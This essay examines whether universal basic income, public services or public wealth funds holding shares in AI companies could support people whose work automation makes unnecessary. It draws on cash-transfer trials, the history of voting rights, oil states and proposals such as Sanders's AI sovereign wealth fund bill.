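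Even without cuts, the income would be modest. The fund is worth $91.9 billion and sent $3.8 billion to the state in a year, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). That is about $124,000 in assets per resident. If the state paid out the whole transfer, leaving none for schools or other services, each resident would get about $430 a month. Alaskan politicians made these cuts while they still depended on residents' work and votes, and a government that needed its people less might cut further.

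### A trial in Texas and Illinois

Alaska pays almost everyone, so researchers have to estimate what residents would have done without the money. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the payment, so any large difference that later appears between recipients and the rest is probably due to the payment.

An American trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900 a year and were no more than three times the federal poverty line. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month with no conditions, while 2,000 received $50. The cash raised household income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) drew on surveys, government employment records and diaries that participants filled in on their phones. Over 95% of participants answered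 the main surveys.

In the revised results, from January 2026, recipients were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job than people in the comparison group, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' own income was about $1,800 (5% to 6%) a year lower, and their household's total income was about $3,200 a year lower, or 28 cents for every extra dollar of cash.

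Recipients spent most of the money on everyday goods and services, and most of the freed time on leisure. Wages and working conditions did not improve, and the data rule out even small gains, although the extra security might have helped people hold out for better jobs. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not clearly start more businesses. They were happier than the comparison group in the first year, but not afterwards. The money may have done more for families. OpenResearch, the non-profit lab behind the study, reports that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

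According to the University of Toronto Department of Economics, OpenAI funded $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments. As an AI company, OpenAI has an interest in showing that cash can make up for lost wages. However, the researchers registered their methods in advance, and their findings do not make a strong case for a UBI.

### A trial in rural Kenya

In 2018 the charity GiveDirectly began paying people in a larger and longer trial in two poor Kenyan counties. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. In 44 villages, every adult gets $0.75 a day, enough for basic food, paid monthly for 12 years. Adults in 80 villages got the same daily sum for two years, and those in 71 villages got about $500 in a single payment. The remaining 100 villages got nothing. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of the charity.

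The researchers surveyed the villages after almost two years. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount, but only those promised 12 years of payments expected much more. Comparing the groups therefore shows how much the promise of future income matters.

People receiving the 12-year payment did not work fewer hours in total. They did less farm work for wages and slightly more work for themselves outside farming, often in small shops. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and their profits nearly doubled. Household spending rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise, and almost all of the increase went to food. People ate 15% to 25% more protein and reported less depression.

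The two-year payment did less for local business than the 12-year income, even though people had received just as much money so far. The one-off $500 did at least as much as the 12-year income. Banerjee and colleagues think this is because starting a shop takes a large sum. People with a long-term income could save up for it, and many joined savings clubs, in which members pay in regularly and take turns to collect the pot. People whose income was about to end had less reason to save. If this is right, a UBI will do less good when people expect politicians to cut it, even if no cut has happened yet.

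*Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) reports that recipients were modestly less likely than non-recipients to go hungry or feel depressed during the COVID-19 pandemic, but lost the extra income from their new businesses. A long-term payment is most useful at such times because it does not depend on having customers.

### What the trials leave open

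People in both trials lived in places where employers still wanted workers. An American recipient who gave up a warehouse job chose to do so, and could probably find another. In the American trial, the $1,000 topped up a household income of about $2,500 a month. In an economy where employers no longer wanted workers, the payment might be a household's only income, and nobody has tested that.

The American payments also lasted only three years. Recipients took more steps to find work in the last year, perhaps because they knew the money was about to stop. People who received payments for life might cut back further on work, or they might spend years on training that would not be worthwhile with temporary payments.

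Payments to a thousand people scattered across parts of Texas and Illinois cannot change rents or wages, as payments to a whole country could. The Kenyan trial covered entire villages, so it captured local effects, but its money came from outside donors, whereas a national UBI would have to collect most of its money from the same economy that received it. Neither trial can show whether a government would keep its promise to pay.

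Both trials measured whether cash payments make people work less. People worked slightly less in the United States, and total hours did not clearly change in Kenya. Heavy automation would make this effect less important. A 5% drop in hours is a real drawback of a UBI when a warehouse needs staff, but it would hardly matter if machines could run the warehouse. How people spend their time and what the money buys would matter far more.

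### Prices, purpose and control

Critics often say that a UBI would simply raise prices, which is right about things that nobody can make more of but much less so about other goods. Suppose a town has 1,000 flats and 1,100 households that want one. If each household gets an extra $1,000 a month and no more flats can be built, landlords can raise rents until 100 households drop out again, and the tenants end up with the same flats and higher rents. If builders can easily add flats, the money leads to more homes.

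The Kenyan results are consistent with this. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices, although their data could have missed a moderate one. They cite another study of one-off payments in the same region, which found inflation of 0.1% after transfers worth 15% of the local economy. Traders can bring in more goods from nearby towns. But people's estimates of their land's value rose by more than all the cash they had received. Some of that increase reflects better buildings, and some may be wishful thinking, since few people sold land.

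A tax-funded UBI would add less to total spending than donors' money did, because it takes from some people what it gives to others. But poorer households spend a larger share of their money on rent and food, so those prices would probably rise. Automated production could make clothes and furniture very cheap, but it wouldn't create more land. A government could raise the payment in line with rents, but some of the increase would go to landlords unless the government also taxed the value of their land.

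People may need work for purpose as well as money. Supporters reply that a UBI would free them to care for relatives, study or make music. The American trial offers little support for this so far, since Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time recipients spent on childcare or self-improvement. In Kenya, cash helped many people start working for themselves, but they had customers nearby and no automated competitors. A UBI leaves people free to find a purpose but does not make others need them.

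Control is the hardest question for supporters of a UBI. The payments let people keep some influence as customers, but if they amount to 13% of GDP and firms, governments and wealthy owners do the rest of the buying, recipients will have only about 13% of the influence that buyers have. An assured income also makes it easier to refuse a bad job or stay on strike longer, but that advantage disappears once machines can do the job. The payment does not change a firm's reasons to automate, and it does not give anyone a vote in how the firm behaves, which a public fund holding its shares might.

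In Kenya, Banerjee and colleagues were puzzled to find that adults with the 12-year income were happier and less depressed but scored lower on "locus of control", a measure of how much people feel they direct their own lives. This single result may not hold up, but it is a reason to doubt that dependable income automatically makes people feel in charge.

A national UBI also covers only people in that country, so an American one would pay nothing to a call-centre worker in Manila who had lost her job to American software. The Kenyan trial shows that sending small sums by phone to thousands of people in a poor country is practical, though it is funded by voluntary donations rather than taxes. People who moved into the villages after enrolment did not qualify, but some moved in anyway, perhaps because trade was better there.

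### Services instead of cash

Instead of paying cash, governments could provide essentials directly. Under universal basic services, everyone can use services such as health care, schooling, housing, public transport and internet access for free or almost free. Many countries already do this with schools and hospitals, and the proposal would extend it to other basic needs.

Services deal with shortages better than cash does. In the town with 1,000 flats, a council can solve the shortage by building another 100 and letting them at low rents, whereas cash alone would have pushed rents up. But a pensioner who never takes the bus gains nothing from free buses, while with cash she could buy what she wants. Firms would also respond to what she buys, whereas officials decide which services to offer, so her control over services depends on elections and on how well public bodies listen. In places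 with few clinics or reliable officials, a phone payment may also be much easier to deliver than a service.

Public services may be no more secure than cash payments. People notice when a dividend falls by half, but a school can go without repairs for years before parents realise how bad its condition is. KTOO cites an investigation by ProPublica, KYUK and NPR, which found that Alaska had badly underfunded maintenance at the schools it owns and left many in disrepair. The state was also paying smaller dividends at the time.

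## Whether states would keep paying people whose work they do not need

A universal payment depends on a government's willingness to keep making it, and some researchers think governments would have less reason to pay people once machines did people's work.

### How a payment could give the state power over people

Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which may be one reason states gave them schools, courts and votes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people give much of this help voluntarily, since even tax collection depends on most people complying without force. Dictators also need guards who are willing to follow orders.

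Automated production would remove much of a state's need for its people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organisation's hold on power, by voting or by revolt. A government that taxes the owners of machines no longer earns much from a healthy, educated population. AI could also help it to spot dissent early, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of countries with valuable minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies.

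The sources of a state's revenue could give early warning that it may neglect its people. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil, they would have much less to lose by neglecting everyone else.

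Paying people to make up for lost wages could weaken their position further. Consider a nurse who earns £35,000 a year and pays about £6,000 in tax. If the government treats nurses badly, they can strike or emigrate, depriving it of their work and taxes. Now suppose a machine does her job and the government pays her £12,000 a year. She no longer has work or taxes to withhold, but the government can threaten to stop her income if she joins a protest. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, where redistribution solves an economic problem by making people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them.

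Rivalry between countries could add to the pressure to cut payments. A government that spends heavily on its residents has less left for data centres and weapons than a rival that does not. Schools and clinics have so far repaid much of their cost by making workers more productive, so generous countries could also be strong. Drago and Laine cite research on ancient warfare to show that technology can change this. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and they ruled. Iron later armed whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI could be more like bronze, because automated weapons need few people.

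One objection is that a very productive economy could afford to look after everyone. If output grew fivefold, a payment that costs 13% of GDP today would cost less than 3%. Drago and Laine reply that neither rivalry nor greed has a natural limit, and that international tensions have risen despite record wealth. They are right that wealth alone does not guarantee generosity, but a payment that takes a smaller share of GDP is still easier to defend.

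### Why ruling elites shared the vote

The history of voting rights can be used to test the idea that rulers share power when they have to. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote when they could have used cash to prevent unrest. They argue that poorer people would not have believed a promise of cash, because rulers could stop paying once the unrest ended. The vote let poorer people set taxes themselves in later years.

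Suppose a poor family earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would raise that to 18. A revolution would leave the family with 15, because fighting destroys much of the country's wealth. Rulers who keep power pay only in years when revolt is possible. If that is one year in four, the family would average 12 a year, so it does better to revolt while it can. The rulers would lose everything in a revolution, so they give the family the vote, and its income rises to 18 every year. If revolt is possible in three years out of four, the family would average 16, and payments alone are enough to prevent a revolution. These numbers only illustrate the logic of the model. Acemoglu and Robinson later issued a correction to it (2018).

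The model helps to explain why Germany's rulers built a welfare state without sharing real power, even though the country had Europe's largest left-wing party. Full democracy came only in 1919. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account, German workers were organised well enough to be a constant threat, so they could expect the benefits to continue. Workers in Britain and France were less organised, and elites there extended the vote.

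In Britain, riots came before the reforms of 1832 and 1867. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 act, said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". That act left most of the population without a vote, but the 1867 act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes grew from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927, though wider voting rights may not have caused all of that increase. Aidt and Jensen found in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that western European states with wider voting rights spent more per person between 1820 and 1913, but that the pattern varied greatly between countries and that the link between voting rights and tax revenue might not be causal.

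Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether the threat of revolution led European countries to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat by counting revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which could inspire rebels and frighten rulers. In 1848, for example, revolutions in France and parts of Germany led to reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. In the study, each additional event nearby was associated with a rise of two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and with 75% higher odds of a major reform. Countries near revolutions might already have been readier for reform, but to explain the whole result, such hidden differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the factors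 the study measured, which included income, education and inequality.

Peaceful pressure also mattered in the 1832 reform. Aidt and Franck compared constituencies and found that violence affected the 1831 election, which the reformers needed to win. When members of parliament voted on the bill itself, they responded to meetings, demonstrations and petitions, but not to violence. People without jobs can still meet, demonstrate and petition.

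This history supports a narrower claim than the one Kulveit and colleagues make. Elites seem to have given way because they feared revolt, and there is less evidence that they did so because they needed workers. Aidt and Jensen found some signs that war led to reform, though, which fits the idea that states reward people when they need soldiers. If fear of revolt was the main cause, automation would have to reach much of the police and army, as well as factories and offices, before governments could become indifferent to their people. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers who never face a threat of revolt don't give people money or the vote.

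People in today's democracies already have the vote, which nineteenth-century workers had to win. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that rulers cannot take it back, because it is hard to exclude people once they have formed political parties. This is often true, but France was an exception. All French men gained the vote after the 1848 revolution, but restrictions in 1850 took it away from 2.8 million of them, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

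### What oil wealth did to democracy

A rentier state is funded by income from assets or resources and does not need to tax its citizens' work. Many oil producers come close to this, so they offer some evidence about how governments behave when they do not need their people's money.

Two rentier states can treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by one man for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats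 build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine doubt that such generosity would last, since a ruler can return to repression once the danger has passed.

It is less clear whether oil makes countries undemocratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that these countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, for example, cannot separate the effect of oil from centuries of different history. So they built long historical datasets and compared each country with itself as its reliance on oil and minerals changed. They found no link between this reliance and either damage to democracy or less complete transitions to it. In the published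 version (2011), they also argued that earlier studies covered too few years.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed Haber and Menaldo's data, which start in 1800. They found that oil held back democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took control of oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. If they are right that government control of the income made the difference, a government that took most of the profits from automated firms to pay its citizens would resemble an oil state after the 1970s more than one before.

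Poor institutions may also cause dependence on resources, rather than result from it. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that countries with abundant resources had better institutions on average. They argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on selling resources, perhaps because other industries do badly there. *Curving the Resource Curse* (Pinckney, 2020) found that oil seems to suppress major nonviolent protest only when a country has a lot of it. A government that gets a tenth of its revenue from automated firms may therefore behave much like any other.

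Countries that were democratic before they became rich in resources have done better than those that were not. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, and by the time it found oil it had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden warns that countries at a different stage may not be able to copy Norway. Botswana is a more hopeful case because it was very poor when it found diamonds, soon after independence in 1966. It has held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed throughout that time. Economists often credit Botswana's success to older Tswana traditions, such as public assemblies where people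 could criticise their chiefs.

Norway and Botswana suggest that an established democracy can manage great wealth without neglecting its people, but both states still needed their citizens. Norway gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and people run its hospitals, army and tax offices. Oil, unlike AI, also runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries. Nobody has seen a democracy in which the state needs almost nothing from its citizens, so the comparison with oil could understate the danger that such a state would neglect them.

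### Pensioners and disabled people

Rich countries already support many people whose work they do not need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that almost every developed country makes large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute, and see no law of nature that would stop these payments from continuing indefinitely. Taxpayers enforce the arrangement on one another. If one rich person cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that pursue him, and the others keep paying because the courts would pursue them too.

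States may pay pensioners partly because pensioners are the parents of today's workers, who expect to become pensioners themselves. An electrician who votes for better pensions is helping his mother now and himself in thirty years. Governments listen to him partly because they need electricians. Many disabled people also have relatives who work, and any worker could become disabled. In a fully automated economy, almost nobody would have a working relative to speak up for them.

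This answer explains why workers support pensions, but it leaves out the pensioners' own votes. Retired people cannot go on strike, yet governments are often reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. If machines did all the work, almost every voter would receive the payment, and it is hard to imagine a majority voting to abolish it. The greater danger is that elections might no longer decide much. Owners of automated firms could fund the main parties or threaten to move production abroad, and a government with automated police could ignore an election it had lost.

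Universal voter support does not fully protect a payment, even in a working democracy. Nearly every voter in Alaska receives the state's dividend, but politicians still cut it, partly to spare the same voters an income tax.

Trammell and Ho also point out a weakness in their own argument. They imagine wealthy machine owners who each give money to everyone else every year, because the other owners would stop cooperating with anyone who refused. This custom could last, but a crisis or a new deal among the owners could end it, and as far as Trammell and Ho know, nobody proposes relying on it. A tax-funded payment is safer as long as the courts and elections that protect it still work.

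### Ways to make payments harder to cut

A constitutional right to a payment would let people sue a government that stopped paying. It would also make the payment harder to abolish, since most countries require more than a simple majority to amend the constitution. The protection would depend on the wording. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects the capital of the state's oil fund but not the dividend paid to residents. A right to a fixed sum would lose value as prices rise, while a right to an "adequate" income would leave judges to decide the amount.

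Politicians can also weaken a right without repealing it. Because France's 1848 constitution promised universal suffrage, legislators restricted it indirectly in 1850 by requiring voters to have lived in one place for three years, which excluded many workers who moved to find jobs. A government could similarly restrict a universal payment by adding conditions about residence or behaviour. Judges can strike down such conditions, but they depend on officials to make the payments they order. Human officials sometimes refuse to carry out an unlawful order, whereas an automated payment system would execute any instruction from its operators.

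Independent trustees could manage the money and pay it out under fixed rules. Suppose a fund has nine trustees who serve nine-year terms, with one replaced each year. A new government would need five years to appoint a majority, and it might lose an election before then. But parliament could change the law that created the trustees unless the constitution protected them. If the money came from yearly taxes, the trustees could pay out only what parliament gave them, so they would need assets of their own. They would also control a great deal of wealth without answering to voters. Letting recipients elect them would make them more accountable, but it would give automated firms a reason to fund their campaigns.

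Cuts are more visible when payments rise automatically, because politicians have to vote for them instead of letting inflation erode the payments. But a later vote can change a formula set in ordinary law. Britain normally raises its state pension by 2.5%, the rise in prices or the growth in average pay, whichever is highest. When the pay figure reached 8.3% in 2021, parliament suspended the link to pay for a year. Linking payments to wages would also be a serious mistake in an automated economy, since payments would stop growing just as people came to depend on them. Setting them as a share of GDP would be better, although the government would still have to collect the money from firms that might move their profits abroad.

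Giving people assets would make them less dependent on yearly political decisions. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control they give people over income-earning capital. With a UBI, people can influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. With a public wealth fund, the government also has a say as a shareholder. With universal basic capital, people hold the shares themselves and receive the dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho also consider devices that would let people switch off some of the machines.

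Past land reforms give some support for giving people assets rather than cash payments. Acemoglu and Robinson describe how South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter of its farmland between 1949 and 1953, because both governments feared communist revolt. Both countries stayed relatively equal for decades without democracy. A government can stop cash payments when the threat passes, but a family that owns a field can go on earning from it. Those families could work the land themselves, whereas a shareholder in an automated factory depends on its managers and on the law.

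Governments can take assets as well as cut benefits. A government could seize everyone's shares, or leave the shares in place and tax away 90% of the dividends. Seizure would probably meet more resistance than a benefit cut, because wealthy owners rely on the same property laws and would worry that their own assets were next. They would worry much less about a special tax on shares that came from the state.

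Most of these protections rely on courts and elections that a government cannot ignore. Only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, and 27% live in closed autocracies, according to the essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Where courts are weak, a constitutional right or a board of trustees would last only as long as the ruler wanted, and people would depend, as in Oman, on his fear of revolt. The essay urges people to secure their protections while they still have leverage. Workers could strike for a constitutional right today, but they may be unable to defend it that way once machines do their jobs.

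## Public funds that own shares in automated firms

A government that has to tax firms every year to pay its people could cut those payments in any budget, whereas a public wealth fund has its own income. Most existing funds were built from oil and gas revenue or trade surpluses. Several politicians and AI companies now want a fund that owns shares in the firms that build AI systems and robots, so that the public's income would rise as machines took over more work.

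A public fund's shares are also harder for a company to escape than a tax on a factory, because the fund owns part of the profit wherever the company moves its machines.

### How a fund gets its shares

A government can buy shares on the stock market, as Norway does with its oil money. A government without spare revenue has to tax or borrow. Buying $7 trillion of shares, the amount in the most ambitious American proposal, would cost more than a year of federal tax revenue. Borrowing makes money as long as the shares earn more than the interest on the debt. If a government borrows $100 billion at 4% and earns 7%, the public gains $3 billion a year. If share prices fall by a third, the government loses $33 billion and still owes the whole debt.

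Royalties build a fund slowly. Alaska puts part of its mineral royalties into its fund, and a government could similarly charge AI companies for training their models on the public's writing and pictures. A 5% royalty on annual sales of $50 billion would bring in $2.5 billion a year. If the fund earned 5% a year and reinvested all of it, it would hold about $83 billion after 20 years.

A levy paid in shares works much faster. The company issues new shares to the fund instead of paying cash, which matters because many AI companies make losses. The cost falls on the existing owners, who now own a smaller part of the company. A company can also give shares voluntarily, but then it chooses the size of the gift and the terms.

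A government that taxes profits already resembles a part-owner. The American federal government takes 21% of a company's taxable profit, which is roughly what it would receive from 21% of the shares if the company paid out everything it earned. Owning shares also gives a government votes, a firmer claim on profits that the company books abroad, and an asset it keeps even if the tax rate is later cut.

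### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill that would put half the stock of the largest American AI companies into public ownership. His Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, calls it a one-time 50% tax on the stock. Sanders argues that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity", so the public should own part of what it earns.

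According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the levy applies to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. They would have 90 days to pay, as would any company that crossed the threshold later. The owners of a robot maker would owe nothing at $199 million in annual sales but lose half the company at $200 million. A levy that rose gradually with sales would avoid this sudden jump.

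The threshold also leaves out most firms that use the machines. A shoe company that buys robots and dismisses its workers would owe nothing, because it makes shoes rather than robots. If competition among robot makers keeps prices low, much of the profit from automation could go to companies like this one, where the fund owns no shares.

AI companies with other businesses would have to split them off within 90 days of the bill becoming law. According to Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, the AI company could not own shares in the other business, lend to it or share directors with it. Even deciding what to separate would be hard for a company like Google, which uses AI throughout its search engine. The American telephone company AT&T took two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so.

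The levy would also continue after the fund received its first shares. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund, and that the government would keep its 50% whenever the company issued more. Suppose such a company is worth $2,000, with the fund and the private owners each holding $1,000, and it raises $100 from a new investor. The company is now worth $2,100. The fund must still own half, or $1,050, and the new investor wants shares worth $100. That leaves $950 for the earlier private owners, so half of the new money has in effect gone to the fund.

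AI companies raise enormous sums to build data centres, so this could burden them more than the original levy, which falls on investment they have already made. They could borrow instead, since a loan creates no new shares, but large debts would make them more likely to fail in a downturn.

### What $7 trillion would pay

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share prices. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, so the payment per person is

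yearly payment = fund value × payout rate / population

which comes to $7 trillion × 5% = $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. That is roughly what a UBI of $1,000 a month would pay in one month. Even this assumes that the government spends the whole sum on cheques, although the bill also lets it spend the money on health care, education and housing.

Americans earn almost $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so $350 billion would replace about 3% of that income. Replacing a tenth, or $1.2 trillion, would require a fund of about $24 trillion. All major sovereign wealth funds together hold a little over $15 trillion, by the bill summary's count. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to be worth $48 trillion, compared with $14 trillion now.

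Supporters can reply that the companies would be worth far more in an economy where machines did most of the work. That is likely, but a fund that owned half of them would still receive at most half of their profits. If automation eliminated $1.2 trillion of wages and every dollar became profit at companies in the fund, the fund's half would be $600 billion, less whatever the companies kept to reinvest. Taxes would recover some of the rest, and growth could add profits that never came from wages, but the fund could not make up the loss without one or the other.

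The first payments might also be hard to make. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, in Roll Call, reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in all, because an equal amount would go to their private owners. The 500 large companies in the S&P 500 index together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Either the early cheques would be much smaller than $1,030, or the companies would have to pay out money they planned to spend on data centres.

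The $7 trillion figure is uncertain because it assumes that share prices would not react to the bill. If investors expected lower profits under public ownership and prices fell by 30%, the fund would start at $4.9 trillion and pay about $720 a person. Companies that have never sold shares to the public have no market price, only the price that the last investors paid. Officials can take half of a company's shares for the levy without knowing what they are worth, but they would need a valuation every year to calculate the 5% payout.

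### Who would vote the shares

Unlike a UBI, Sanders's bill is meant to give the public a say in what AI companies do. Seven commissioners would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress provided, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The seats would include one each for labour, AI safety and privacy. The law would require the commissioners to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency.

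The commission would also put its own representatives on each company's board. According to the American Action Forum, these directors would have to pursue the commission's goals even when that hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders but could not pass one alone. Sanders told reporters that the directors could try to stop decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs.

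The commissioners' goals would often conflict. If they stopped an AI company from selling software that replaces call-centre staff, they would protect those jobs but reduce everyone's cheque. A foreign rival might sell the same software anyway. Residents could influence the choice only by voting for the president and senators who choose the commissioners, which is a weaker power than the seamstress's or nurse's power to stop working.

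A share of a company's profits does not always bring an equal share of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special share, held by the founders' own company, that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. Another class of shares lets a trust choose most of the directors. A public fund that took only half of Anthropic's ordinary shares would receive half of any profit paid out but at most a quarter of the general vote. Sanders's levy covers every class of share, which is probably the only way to prevent this, though lawyers could argue for years about what half of a single founders' share means.

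### What would happen in a crash

Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses, not the federal government. That is true in that the fund would have borrowed nothing to get its shares, but people who relied on the cheques would lose income. The payout depends on the shares' average market value, so it would fall gradually. If the average covered five years and the fund dropped from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the payment would fall from $1,030 to about $930 in the first year. If the fund stayed at $3.5 trillion, the payment would reach about $515 in the fifth year.

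There is a good argument for holding AI shares despite the risk, because the fund would work like insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares fall but people keep their jobs, and if AI replaces workers, the shares should rise just as wages disappear. However, if open-weight models became good enough to do most office work, firms could replace their clerks while the AI companies that had spent billions on their own models collapsed. A fund that also owned the firms using AI, along with land and energy companies, would cover people in more of these cases, but the ban on selling would stop Sanders's commission from spreading its holdings.

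A government that owned half of an industry would also find it hard to let a large company fail. The bill forbids spending the fund's money on bailouts, but Congress could still use other money, and millions of voters expecting dividends would give it a reason to.

### Smaller stakes from companies and governments

AI companies have proposed milder versions. In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in growth from AI. The company describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory". Roll Call reports that Sanders wants to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports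 in July said that OpenAI had discussed giving the American government 5% of the company. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, that stake would be worth $70 billion, and paying out 5% of it each year would give each American about $10 a year.

In *Investing in the public benefit*, published on 18 October 2026, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to its stockholders' approval. The fund does not belong to the public. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund could make large donations to charities or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic names workers displaced by AI as one possible concern. Anthropic will not use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

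The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic decides who benefits. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts its stake at about 847 million Class N shares, which have no ordinary voting rights. At around $95 a share, the stake was worth about $80 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $12. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 13% on the second, which would have cut the stake's value by more than $10 billion.

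*Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (UA.News) relays a report that the baseline is the flotation price of $83, so the first increase would come at about $124.50. A 7% stake would then be worth nearly $150 billion. The rising percentage is sensible because it gives the fund a larger part of the company when AI has earned the most. But it depends on the board, and researchers in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* note that the company keeps much freedom to judge its own public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when that benefit is costly.

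The American government has become a large shareholder without creating a fund. It owns stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and President Trump has considered adding the chipmaker Nvidia. Asked about OpenAI and Anthropic, he told *TIME* "I might". The biggest holding so far is in another chipmaker, Intel, where the government invested $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the shares and took no seat on the board. That stake rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within weeks, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. It is still worth more than four times what the government invested. Tad DeHaven, a Cato policy analyst, points out that no formal fund exists and that a president cannot create one by executive order.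 As a result, no rule gives residents any of the gain.

British proposals have tended to be smaller and broader. In 2018 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a London think tank, suggested a citizens' wealth fund that would grow to £186 billion by 2030 and give £10,000 to each British-born person at 25. A 4% payout from such a fund would be about £7.4 billion a year. That is little more than £100 for each person in the country, but given to a single age group it could pay for a training course or a deposit on a flat. The grant would not help a 50-year-old accountant who had just lost her job to automation.

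Some American states spend their funds' income on services. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico have mainly used theirs for education.

### How Norway runs its fund

Norway has the best-known public investment fund. Parliament created it in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. It is now worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, and owns about 1.5% of all listed shares in the world.

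Under Norway's spending rule, the government should, over time, spend only what it expects the fund to earn after inflation. It put that figure at 4% in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017. If the estimate is right, the fund keeps its buying power forever. At 3%, the rule provides more than $10,000 per resident a year, which goes into the national budget alongside taxes. Parliament can spend more in a recession, so the rule is a strong custom rather than a hard limit. Sanders's bill would pay out 5%. A fund that did so while earning 3% after inflation would lose nearly a fifth of its buying power in ten years.

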